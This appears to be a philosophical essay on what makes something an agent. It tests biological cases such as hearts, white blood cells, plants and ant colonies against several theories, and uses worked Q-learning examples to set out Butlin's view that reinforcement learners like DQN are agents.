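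"Adapt" can mean simply "change" or "change so as to suit". If any change is enough, a river might pass the test. When its floods cut into a softer bank, the river shifts its course and its later floods behave differently. Kenton and colleagues can answer that the river's policy, the physics of flowing water, stays the same. But a modeller could treat the shape of the channel as part of the policy. They accept that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on the modeller's choice of variables, and a reader commenting on their summary objects that nothing clearly separates the variables in a system from the mechanisms that govern them. If "adapt" means "change so as to suit", the river is easier to exclude because its new course suits nothing, but this meaning already assumes a standard of success.

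### Modelling what might happen

A system could also adapt by predicting the consequences of its options. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) defines the essential property of an agent as the ability to build counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. He intends the definition to cover natural and artificial agents. A fox outside a burrow would have this ability if it could represent what would happen if it dug and what would happen if it waited. A bacterium that only compares the present sugar concentration with an earlier one probably wouldn't.

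Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, had set out a related view using the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes systems as reducing "free energy". Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising a system's observations are, given a model of how the world produces them. Some systems reduce it only from moment to moment. Others also reduce the free energy they expect in the future, by modelling the results of different actions. The weather and evolution fit the mathematics of the first kind, but Beni and Friston deny that either is goal-directed in the way an agent is.

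A system that models the outcomes of its actions can predict them wrongly, so there is a standard of success for its predictions. But accurate prediction doesn't give the system a goal. Suppose a chess program works out what would follow from each legal move and then picks a move at random. If modelling outcomes were sufficient for agency, the program would be an agent, even though it pursues no goal in choosing its moves. The standard for its predictions would satisfy Butlin's necessity claim as worded, but the premise that every agent pursues a goal would be false.

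Beni and Friston avoid this result because their agents use the model to select actions, favouring those with lower expected free energy. They describe a goal as an intended future state that may not come about, so failure is possible by definition. They therefore agree with Butlin about the systems their theory covers. It is doubtful that the theory covers all agents, since they call the capacity both a minimal kind of agency and a human-like one. If minimal agency required this capacity, bacteria and perhaps many simple animals would not be agents.

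### Whether organismal agency explains anything

Some biologists object to applying the concept of agency to such simple organisms. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it throughout biology risks attributing a hidden kind of self-awareness to all life. He and Gawne argue that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and a cognitive kind that occurs only in some animals with complex nervous systems. On their view, yeast, ferns and mammals share no goal-directedness beyond adaptation for a theory of agency to explain.

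Wound healing is one of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples. The claim that an organism heals because it has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will fail, and no instrument can detect the goal. Biologists explain healing by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth, and use natural selection to explain why those signals work as they do. DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that "the organism as a whole" can be an experimentally testable cause, because nobody can disturb the whole without disturbing its parts.

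In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that they chose too broad a target. He agrees that the claim that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency would be bold and would need strong evidence. Less ambitious positions are available. Desmond and Huneman describe one that treats talk of agency as a convenient shorthand for explanations by natural selection, and another that holds that organisms really have purposes that science cannot leave out. Desmond and Huneman prefer a third position, inspired by Kant, that rational beings cannot avoid understanding organisms as agents, although agency is not a physical property like mass.

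Fulda answers such doubts more directly, arguing that a mechanism and a goal explain different things about the same event. The mechanism of a bacterium's swimming explains how it reached the sugar by a particular route, but not why it would have used another response from its repertoire in different circumstances. The goal of obtaining food explains this pattern of responses, and an experimenter can test the explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the response changes to suit them.

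Fulda compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, yet physicists can describe how they all flow without mentioning those molecules. Viscosity is a real property, although it has no molecular definition. Fulda suggests that agency could likewise be a real pattern of behaviour that different mechanisms produce. The theory of agency would describe the pattern, and the study of self-maintenance would explain how organisms produce it.

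The comparison shows that a concept can be scientifically respectable without referring to mechanisms, but not that agency is as useful a concept as viscosity. Physicists can measure viscosity and use it in equations to predict how an unfamiliar fluid will flow. DiFrisco and Gawne can also reply that a mechanistic explanation may include the surroundings and the alternative pathways, as when biologists explain a stem cell's development by signals from nearby tissue. Fulda's case would be stronger if attributing a goal to an organism led biologists to a correct prediction they would not have made from its mechanisms and evolutionary history.

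Even if the sceptics are right, they have not found an agent that lacks a standard of success. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that selection has shaped organisms to find mates and fight infections, and that the mechanisms for doing so can go wrong. But they deny that this makes a bacterium an agent, any more than pumping blood makes a heart one.

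## Why having a standard of success is not enough

A heart can pump well or badly according to both the selection account and the self-maintenance account. If having a non-arbitrary standard of success were enough to make something an agent, hearts, kidneys and eyelids would be agents.

If we called a fox's organs agents because they have standards of success, we would need another word to mark the difference between the fox and its heart. The argument against sufficiency doesn't depend on organs, though, because even an undoubted agent can have activities with a standard of success that aren't actions. A fox can digest a vole well or badly, but digesting, unlike hunting, is not an action.

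It is harder to say what the heart lacks. It is active, because its own pacemaker cells keep it beating after a surgeon cuts its nerves for a transplant. It also responds to circumstances. When more blood fills it between beats, its muscle stretches further and contracts harder, pumping out the extra blood. Most answers start instead from the fact that the heart is part of something else.

### Burge on the whole organism

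In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, the philosopher Burge (2009) looks for the simplest kind of agency, which he calls primitive agency. For Burge, an action is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism. It comes from the individual's "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems. He repeats this account in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats perception similarly. Unconscious processes in the visual system turn patterns of light into a perception of an object, but the perception belongs to the whole animal.

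Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, collects Burge's examples. Eating, swimming, mating, navigating and caring for young are actions. Shivering, coughing, sneezing and freezing in a car's headlights are passive behaviour of the whole organism. Muscle spasms, the firing of nerve cells and the simplest reflexes belong only to subsystems, so they are not behaviour.

The same division applies to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. When it eats, it turns its whole body so that its gullet faces the food, and Burge counts this as an action. When proteins pass through its membrane, the paramecium as a whole does nothing. A heartbeat is like the movement of the proteins because a subsystem produces it.

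It is hard to say what makes a capacity "central". For large animals, Burge suggests that the central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls. But Pollon points out that the brain also controls shivering and coughing, which are supposed to be passive. One could count only the cerebral hemispheres as central, but much of their work involves representing the world, and Burge wants an account that also covers creatures without such representations. A paramecium has no nervous system, and its nearest equivalent, the nucleus, helps to regulate almost everything in the cell. The nucleus also doesn't directly steer the paramecium's swimming, which depends on sensors and electrical changes at the cell's surface.

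Burge writes, "I doubt that there is an independent criterion for whole-individual agency." He gives as much weight to the fact that an amoeba is eating as to any finding about its central capacities. Pollon objects that this makes the account impossible to test. If biologists found nothing in common between the control of eating and the control of swimming, Burge could revise his description of central capacities or drop an example, and still claim to have identified a real kind of agency. Someone who thinks action requires beliefs and desires could protect that view in a similar way, by keeping the same human examples and explaining away the rest, and so could someone who counts anything that moves independently as an agent.

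This is a strong objection to the idea of central capacities, but a weaker one to the claim that the heart isn't an agent. We don't have to find an animal's centre to know that its heart is one of its parts. But being a part can't by itself rule out agency, because an ant is part of a colony and may still be an agent. Burge therefore needs to say which wholes matter, and we can't work that out from his list of examples.

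### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) tries to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). Frankfurt looks for the difference in what controls a movement while it is happening, not in what caused it beforehand.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out the proposal that a movement is purposive if something is ready to correct its course when other forces interfere, and if whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the correction. If a gust of wind pushes a walking spider sideways, the gust explains why the spider is off course, but not why its legs then carry it back. The corrections need not happen. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be content with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but still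 guides the car by being ready and able to intervene.

Some purposive movements are not actions. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and they would narrow again if the light came back. Frankfurt holds that a mechanism within the person, not the person, guides this movement. A spider crossing a table, by contrast, guides its own legs. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a walking spider's movements have an aim for the spider itself.

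Frankfurt's spider example also counts against theories that define action by intentions or reasons, since the spider seems to act without either. The notes in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raise the question of whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and point to research on spider cognition. If spiders have intentions, the argument needs a simpler animal, but there is still a difference between an animal guiding its legs and its pupils widening.

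A heart adjusts its beat to the blood it receives but, as with the pupils, the animal doesn't seem to guide the adjustment. Yet nerve cells and muscles also produce the corrections to the spider's leg movements. Frankfurt accepts that mechanisms are involved in both cases and says that, when we act, the activity of such a mechanism *is* our guidance. The idea of correction doesn't tell us when a mechanism's activity counts as the agent's own.

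Di Nucci notes the related danger that, if control is something we do, defining action in terms of control is circular. He avoids this by treating guidance as a readiness to intervene, which the coasting driver has without doing anything. We still have to know who or what the agent is, however, before we can ask whether it was ready. Frankfurt's distinction therefore lets us sort the movements of things we already recognise as agents, but is little help in assessing the claim that a heart is an agent in its own right.

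### Individuality and interactional asymmetry

In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues defined more specifically what must do the guiding. It must be a self-sustaining network (individuality) and the active source of its interactions with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). They add that an agent is not driven by an isolated module inside it.

They consider two simpler ways to define asymmetry, but both have problems. The first requires the agent to supply the energy for its actions, which a gliding bird mostly doesn't do. It gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. The second requires statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. This evidence can be hard to get, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls are in nearly the same physical situation once they are in the air. The only difference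 may be a split second at the edge, which statistical measures would probably fail to detect without many nearly identical dives and falls to compare.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by whether a system alters the conditions of its own interaction. They write this as three equations:

1. dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
2. dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
3. Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations give the rate at which each state changes, which depends on both states. Q stands for the conditions that shape this mutual influence, and p for some of those conditions. The third equation, the asymmetrical one, describes how p changes over a limited period T depending on the state of the system. The diver's muscle movements during the jump change such a condition, from contact with solid ground to free fall, and gravity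 then pulls the diver down.

Suppose a lizard on a hot rock warms at a rate of k × (E − S), where E is the rock's temperature, S is the lizard's, and k depends on how much of the lizard's belly touches the rock. To use invented figures, if the rock is at 40 degrees, the lizard is at 35 and k is 0.1 per minute, the lizard warms by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 degrees a minute. If it lifts its belly and k falls to 0.02, it warms by only 0.1 degrees a minute. A stone at 35 degrees on the same rock exchanges heat by the same kind of law, but it can't change its own k.

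A critic could reply that the lizard's posture is just another part of S. The third equation would then become part of the first, and the lizard and the rock would again be two things that affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be turned into ordinary variables in a way that restores the symmetry. But they admit that deciding what counts as a change of this kind is a potential problem for their mathematics. The lizard clearly differs from the stone, but in some cases modellers must use their own judgement as well as the equations.

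They apply their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
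| Bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas meets none of the conditions for agency because only the container holds it together. Osmosis and the kitten count against the claim that having a standard of success is enough for agency. In passive osmosis, water moves through a cell's membrane without the cell doing any work. If this happens to bring the concentration of sugar inside the cell to a good level, it meets one of the cell's needs, as the mother's warmth meets one of the kitten's. In both cases, the standard of success comes from the individual, but the individual doesn't bring about the success.

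In one respect these are better counterexamples than the heart. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system itself to generate the norm, but the standard for a heart's pumping comes from the body's needs. On their account, the heart therefore fails the norm condition as well as the individuality condition. It meets Butlin's broader condition, which doesn't require the norm to be self-generated. A self-generated standard would bring us closer to agency, but the kitten shows that even this isn't enough.

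### Functions exercised on the environment

A heart also works inside the body. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) build on earlier work by Mossio and Alvaro Moreno and use this to distinguish agency from other biological functions. Many functions in the causal circle that maintains an organism act on its other parts, but only those that govern the organism's relationship with its environment count as agency. Pumping blood is therefore a function but not an action, whereas a rabbit's foraging is both.

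This explains how the heart differs from the fox without requiring us to find a centre of control. Virenque and Mossio allow functional parts and subsystems to control the interaction, provided they belong to the circle and the interaction helps maintain it.

But the line falls in a different place from Frankfurt's. Pupil dilation changes how much light enters the eye, and sweating changes how much heat the body loses to the air. Both seem to govern the body's exchange with its environment, so both would be actions. Digestion may be an action too, since food in the gut comes from outside and hasn't yet entered the body's tissues.

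Virenque and Mossio also describe a more demanding kind of agency, in which a system modifies its interactions to cope with changing conditions. The problem remains, because sweating is a way of coping with heat. They could count sweating as minimal agency and leave the difference between sweating and running to a theory of more complex agents. The account would still exclude the heart, but it would no longer distinguish what an animal does from what its organs do.

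### Organs, cells and colonies

Ordinary animals are a weak test of these accounts, because in them the body, the individual and the organism are the same thing. The accounts disagree about things that are parts of organisms or have organisms as parts. In this table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from an account and not stated by its author.

| Case | Burge | Frankfurt | Barandiaran and colleagues | Virenque and Mossio |
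|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart beating outside the body | No* | No* | Probably not* | No* |
| Single heart-muscle cell | No* | No* | Not in beating, perhaps in pumping ions* | Not in beating, perhaps in pumping ions* |
| White blood cell chasing a bacterium | Unclear* | Unclear* | Doubtful* | Yes |
| Plant turning to the sun | No | Unclear* | Yes* | Yes |
| Ant colony | No* | Unclear* | Possibly* | Possibly* |

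Physiologists can keep an animal's heart beating outside the body by supplying it with warm fluid that contains oxygen and sugar. Its pumping no longer helps maintain an organism. But in some set-ups the heart itself drives the fluid through the vessels that feed its muscle, so the beating and the flow sustain each other. Read literally, the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues comes close to counting this heart as an agent, much as it did with the candle flame. They could reasonably reply that the heart only circulates what the experimenter supplies and does nothing to obtain more. But then whether a system is an agent depends on how it deals with its surroundings, not simply on whether it is an organ.

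Some heart-muscle cells keep twitching in a dish. The twitching does nothing for the cell, so it isn't an action under either self-maintenance account. Yet the cell also pumps ions (charged atoms or molecules) across its membrane, which keeps its internal chemistry within the limits it needs. Barandiaran and colleagues mention ion pumping as one of the simplest examples of active regulation. A heart-muscle cell might therefore be an agent when it pumps ions but not when it beats, although the body needs it to beat. The cell might also be an agent while the heart it belongs to is not.

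White blood cells are more tempting candidates for agency. A well-known film by the biologist David Rogers shows one pushing past red blood cells in pursuit of a bacterium. According to a report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023), the story we see in the film feels dangerously anthropomorphic, but there is no obvious reason to deny purposes to simpler organisms if we recognise them in ourselves.

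An amoeba that hunted the way a white blood cell does would be an agent for Burge, who counts an amoeba's eating as an action. The white blood cell belongs to a larger organism, but it is odd that this matters so much when the two cells behave alike. Virenque and Mossio list the white blood cell's pursuit as an action. But on their criterion an action helps to maintain the organisation that makes it possible, and the pursuit mainly protects the body, since white blood cells often die soon after eating bacteria. If the body is the agent because it benefits, a person is acting whenever one of these cells chases a bacterium. If the cell is the agent, it is acting mostly for the body's survival.

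The accounts disagree more sharply about plants. A shoot bends towards the light because the cells on its shaded side grow longer, and the plant receives more light as a result. Virenque and Mossio count this as an action, and it also seems to satisfy the 2009 definition. Burge excludes plants because people don't usually regard them as behaving at all. Pollon replies that biologists do write about plant behaviour. Common usage is weak support for the exclusion, since usage varies and Burge offers no other reason.

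Accounts of agency differ on what counts as a "whole", as an ant colony shows. Harvester ants leave the nest to forage more often when others are returning quickly with seeds, so the colony adjusts its search to the food supply without any ant directing it. Burge would probably exclude the colony because it isn't an individual organism with central capacities. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, think an agent's regulation can't come from a subsystem that acts as a central controller, because a controller with its own fixed norm would be an external constraint on the rest of the system. In this respect, a colony without a ruler fits their account better than an animal with a dominant brain. They also allow agency at the social level, if the colony's processes sustain one another in the right way.

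### Defining the whole

Burge and Frankfurt don't define the whole independently of agency. Burge relies on examples that we already recognise as actions, and Frankfurt relies on a difference between the agent and the mechanisms within it. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the whole as a self-sustaining network. We can find out whether a set of processes depend on one another, and whether each would run down alone, without first asking whether the system acts. At least in this sense, a "whole system" can therefore be defined without presupposing agency, as they claim.

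However, the definition can fit several wholes nested inside one another, such as a cell, a body and perhaps a colony. These can all be agents without contradiction, because each deals with its own surroundings. But we also need to know which activities belong to the body as a whole and which belong only to its parts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the regulation must emerge from the system as a whole, and admit that this is difficult to spell out.

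Responding to the state of the whole does not distinguish an activity of the whole from an activity of one of its parts, because the parts can respond to that state too. A fox's heart beats faster when the fox runs or takes fright, and its pupils widen in fear as well as in the dark.

A similar problem affects theories of human action. The dissertation *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* asks how a movement caused by a belief or desire can count as something the whole agent does, and answers with a normative account of what a self-moving agent is. Such an account helps with minimal agency only if we can state the norms without already knowing which things are agents.

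Fulda looks for the whole in an organism's behaviour rather than in its internal control. He describes agency as a "gross behavioral capacity" to respond to affordances, the opportunities and threats in an organism's surroundings. Bacteria can have this capacity without thinking. Pollon more specifically proposes "utopic behavior", in which an organism moves towards the best overall place for it, given several needs that may compete. His examples include the water flea *Daphnia*, which travels up and down in lakes each day. Food is usually richer near the surface, but fish can see their prey there in daylight, so the best depth depends on both food and danger.

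This suggests a way to distinguish a whole organism's activity from a part's. When a *Daphnia* changes depth, it balances feeding against safety, whereas its heart only pumps. Experimenters can test whether the animal is doing this, without assuming that it is an agent, by changing the light, the food or the signs of predators and watching where it goes.

Trading off needs isn't enough for agency, because the body also does this internally. When an animal runs from danger, its blood vessels send more blood to the muscles and less to the gut. Pollon excludes such cases by requiring movement from place to place. He recognises that this may look ad hoc, but argues that ordinary human actions have the same structure. The requirement also excludes a rooted plant, even if it balances its need for light against its need for water. A less restrictive condition would require a self-sustaining system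 to balance its needs by interacting with its environment. That would exclude the heart and the redirection of blood but could still include the plant, and it wouldn't rely on the idea of an agent. But it would still tie agency to an organism's needs, whereas Butlin's response to the heart example relies on how a system came to have its goals.

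## Learning from consequences as the source of goals

Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who tied agency to learning. For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought controls. He wrote, "The thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer, *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007). A creature that can think and move is therefore not an agent if its thoughts don't help explain its movements.

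### Dretske's three conditions

Suppose a bird exploring a field pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. After a few more, it pecks at red pellets and ignores other things. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because it meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature of the environment, E. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
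2. The system learns to produce outputs of some type B when it is in an R-state. The bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E. Pecking in that state brought food because there were usually pellets in front of the bird.

The correlation between the visual state and the red pellets therefore helps explain why the bird pecks. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would usually have brought nothing, and the bird would not have learned to peck. Dretske holds that learning turns the state into an indicator of red pellets, so that it represents them. The bird then "thinks" that there are red pellets in front of it, and this thought makes it peck because of what the thought is about.

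Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory. If he is right, Dretske has not shown that the bird has a thought. But learning could still be necessary for agency, which is the part of the theory Butlin needs.

### Thermostats, flowers and Dennett's question

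A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection and the thermostat never learned it. The scarlet gilia must also have an internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change in its flowers. In another passage that Bauer quotes, Dretske objects to botanists saying that such a plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, because it would change colour whether or not it attracted any. By contrast, a bird that stopped getting food from red pellets would eventually stop pecking at them.

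But success probably mattered in the plant's evolution. If the colour change spread because it attracted pollinators, today's plants have it because of its effects, just as the bird pecks because of the effects of pecking. Dennett (1991) challenged Dretske on this point in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. According to Butlin, Dennett's objection is that it is unclear why learning has to establish the link between conditions, internal states and behaviour, when evolution or design could do so. Dennett (1974) had already drawn a close analogy between natural selection and the law of effect, the psychological principle that animals tend to repeat rewarded behaviour.

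One reply is that plants and simple artefacts would count as agents if learning were not required. Butlin calls this unsatisfying, and it does assume that these things are not agents, which Dretske has to justify. Butlin suggests that agents might also need autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning some independence from their designers' knowledge or, more generally, from the information that shaped their initial form. He admits that a full defence would need more than this, but grants Dretske the point to discuss a different problem.

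Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must belong to it. He proposes that the agent comes to own this mechanism by learning which behaviour succeeds. His example is a simple learning program called the Projective Simulation (PS) model. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow and then steps left or right, and the program blocks the attack if it steps the same way. The arrows initially have no meaning for the program, but rewards strengthen the internal connections that lead to successful blocks. The designers write the learning rule, but the program gradually takes over control of how it responds to each arrow.

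This explains why learned connections might belong to a machine in a way that an engineer's wiring does not. The explanation works less well for plants, since nobody else controls the scarlet gilia and its inherited mechanisms seem to be as much its own as the bird's learned ones. Räz's view also implies that none of us was an agent at birth, a surprising consequence that he accepts.

### AlexNet and the Instrumental view

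Butlin's main objection to Dretske's conditions is that they are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it received an image and assigned a probability to each category. An algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that the correct answer would be more likely next time. After enough images, a pattern of activity inside the network might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to output "panda". Training produced this link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions.

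Butlin thinks that AlexNet pursues no goal and that calling it an agent would be unnatural. A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent, and Butlin has no independent proof that it isn't. But he identifies a difference between AlexNet and DQN, the game-playing program, that could explain why only DQN seems to pursue a goal.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, so its feedback included the correct output for each input. Its outputs had no effect on its later inputs. If it misclassified a panda as a bear, the next picture did not change. DQN learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards that did not indicate which move would have been best, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. To play well, it had to learn which moves led to situations where it could score, even if those moves earned no points themselves.

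Butlin uses this difference to state what he calls the Instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. It produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, and does so because of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs lead from one input to another influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

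An episode is a series of inputs and outputs, such as one game. The two clauses have to work together, because the learning itself must be sensitive to instrumental value.

### How a later reward changes an earlier choice

DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. This value is the total reward the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the system calculates an update error:

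R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's current estimate of the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much that later value counts. If the reward plus the discounted value of that action is greater than the old estimate, Q(s, a), the error is positive and the estimate rises. The step size determines how much of the error the system adds to the old estimate.

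A learner in state s₁ has two options. "Grab" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Advance" gives a reward of 0 and leads to s₂, where "collect" gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When an action ends the episode, the later value is 0 because nothing follows.

On the first pass along each route:

- Grab has an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its value rises to 0.5.
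- Advance has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at 0.
- Collect has an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its value rises to 5.

At this point the learner rates grabbing above advancing. On the second pass:

- Grab has an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its value rises to 0.75.
- Advance has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25.
- Collect has an error of 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, so its value rises to 7.5.

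The learner now rates advancing above grabbing, although advancing has never earned a point. The estimate for advancing rose because that action led to a state where the learner had already found a reward. With enough passes, the values approach 1 for grabbing, 9 for advancing and 10 for collecting. In a longer chain of actions, credit would keep moving back one step at a time.

If γ is 0, the update error is R − Q(s, a). The value of advancing stays at 0 no matter how often the learner takes that route, while the value of grabbing still rises to 0.75 after two passes. In s₂ the learner learns that collecting is worth 10, but it never learns to prefer the action that takes it there. It gets reward as feedback and its actions affect its later inputs, so it fits the usual description of reinforcement learning. Yet by the Instrumental view it doesn't seem to be an agent, because the next state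 doesn't affect how it learns.

A learner can take the smaller reward without being insensitive in this way. With γ at 0.05, the value of advancing would settle at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the learner would prefer to grab. It would still learn from where advancing leads, but would give the later reward very little weight.

### Which machines qualify

Several kinds of system could come to choose "advance" in this example. The table applies Butlin's verdicts to them:

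| System | Why it advances | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, as in DQN | The value of collecting has raised the value of advancing | Yes |
| R-Max, a model-based learner | It has learned where each action leads and looks two steps ahead | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Episodes in which it advanced earned an average of 10, and the others earned 1 | Yes |
| Planner | It calculates the best route from a model that a programmer supplied | No |
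| Supervised mimic | Its training examples said "advance" | No |

DQN can't store a separate value for every possible screen, so it uses a neural network to estimate the values. Butlin counts it as an agent because it learns to select moves for their contribution to later rewards. Engineers train it separately on each game, and it loses the ability to play one game when they train it on another.

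R-Max keeps tables of where each action is likely to lead and of the reward to expect in each state. It uses them to work out the consequences of its options a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo control plays many episodes with the same policy, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then changes its policy to favour actions with higher averages. It doesn't record where its actions lead, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because the states they lead to affect the reward totals and so affect what it learns.

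A planner makes much the same calculation as R-Max, but Butlin says it is not an agent, because it has not learned anything and has little autonomy. He says the same of a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze. The verdict on the planner is harder to accept once R-Max has finished learning. If R-Max's tables now match the ones the programmer gave the planner, the two systems will choose in the same way for the same immediate reasons and differ only in where the tables came from.

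In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among several levers that give rewards at different, unknown rates. The system learns which lever is best and tries to maximise its total reward, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Butlin concludes that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents, because they don't need to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

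However, pulling an unfamiliar lever can be a means to later reward, since it provides information that improves later choices. A system that deliberately gave up a likely payout to learn more would be acting instrumentally, even though the levers stayed the same. Butlin's "not generally" leaves room for exceptions, and he could include such a system by treating what it has learned as part of its state.

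The same issue divides him from Räz. If the attacker's next arrow doesn't depend on whether the PS model blocked the last attack, the game is like a bandit problem in which an arrow shows which lever will pay. The model would then gain control in Räz's sense without meeting the Instrumental view's requirements. Dretske's bird is in much the same position if it learns only that pecking at red things brings food immediately. It meets the requirements more clearly if it can also learn to turn over leaves to uncover the pellets.

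### Frozen systems and mimics

Butlin defines an agent as something that performs actions, and an action as an output with the right kind of history. On this definition, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its moves. Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and then run it with a fixed policy. DQN remains an agent after this because its past learning still explains its moves. Butlin sees some appeal in a different definition, which he does not adopt, that counts anything with the capacity to learn from instrumental value as an agent. Under that definition, DQN would be an agent before its first game, when its moves were random, and would stop being one when its engineers fixed its policy.

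He argues that agents are interesting because they can act. A theory of agency needs an account of action anyway, because not everything an agent does is an action. A history of learning can also supply a standard of success. Suppose engineers freeze DQN and then swap the left and right controls, so it keeps steering into obstacles it had learned to avoid. Its training shows that it is failing, whereas someone who looked only at its present behaviour could invent a reward for hitting obstacles and call this a success.

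In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. They are not defining agency there, but anyone who thinks that agents must keep adapting will deny that a frozen DQN is an agent, because it cannot adapt to the swapped controls. Butlin could reply that it is an agent, but an inflexible one.

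A harder case is a network trained by supervised learning to copy the move DQN makes on every screen. This mimic's moves would be learned and would have instrumental value, but Butlin argues that this value does not affect how the mimic learns and only explains why its training data contain those moves. In the earlier example, if collecting stopped bringing reward during training, a Q-learner would eventually switch to grabbing, but the mimic would go on learning to advance until somebody changed its examples.

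A DQN frozen after training and a perfect mimic of it would behave identically in every situation, so someone who wanted only to predict their moves would have no reason to call only one of them an agent. Butlin has to say that agency depends on why a system behaves as it does. He accepts the same consequence for swampman, who would not be an agent when he first walked out of the swamp.

Copying raises a further problem for this position. An engineer could copy the frozen DQN's weights to a second computer. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations and not algorithms, so the copy seems to be a separate system, and it has never played a game. It would be strange if the copy lacked agency just because it runs on a different computer. But if the copy is an agent because of the original's history, a system doesn't need to have done the learning itself. The mimic's moves also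 depend on DQN's history, so it is unclear why the mimic would not be an agent too.

Butlin could answer that copying preserves the weights that reward shaped, while supervised training produces new weights and keeps them because they match the examples. The difference is real, and it resembles how hearts inherit their functions from earlier hearts. But this answer makes agency depend on the ancestry of a system's internal structure, which departs from Räz's idea that an agent gains control through its own experience.

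A further puzzle concerns a Q-learner that starts, by chance, with values of 1 for grabbing, 9 for advancing and 10 for collecting. Every update error is then 0, so training changes nothing. Butlin's account of learning covers feedback that preserves features as well as feedback that modifies them, so the learner could become an agent as the feedback confirmed its values, even though its behaviour would stay exactly the same.

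One could avoid these puzzles by looking only at the immediate causes of an output, such as reasoning at the moment of choice. Butlin objects that it is hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN this way, since neither does much reasoning when it responds to an input.

### Search and action for reasons

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) gives reasoning a larger role. He assumes that agency takes a range of forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons.

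The earlier example shows why search might matter. Suppose a Q-learner and a model-based learner have both learned to advance, and collecting then stops yielding reward. An experimenter puts each of them directly into s₂ five times to learn this. The Q-learner's value for collecting halves each time, falling from 10 to about 0.3. When it returns to s₁, its value for advancing is still 9 because it hasn't advanced since the change. It needs four more trips before that value drops below 1 and it switches to grabbing. The model-based learner can switch immediately because it predicts that advancing leads to s₂ and that s₂ now yields little reward.

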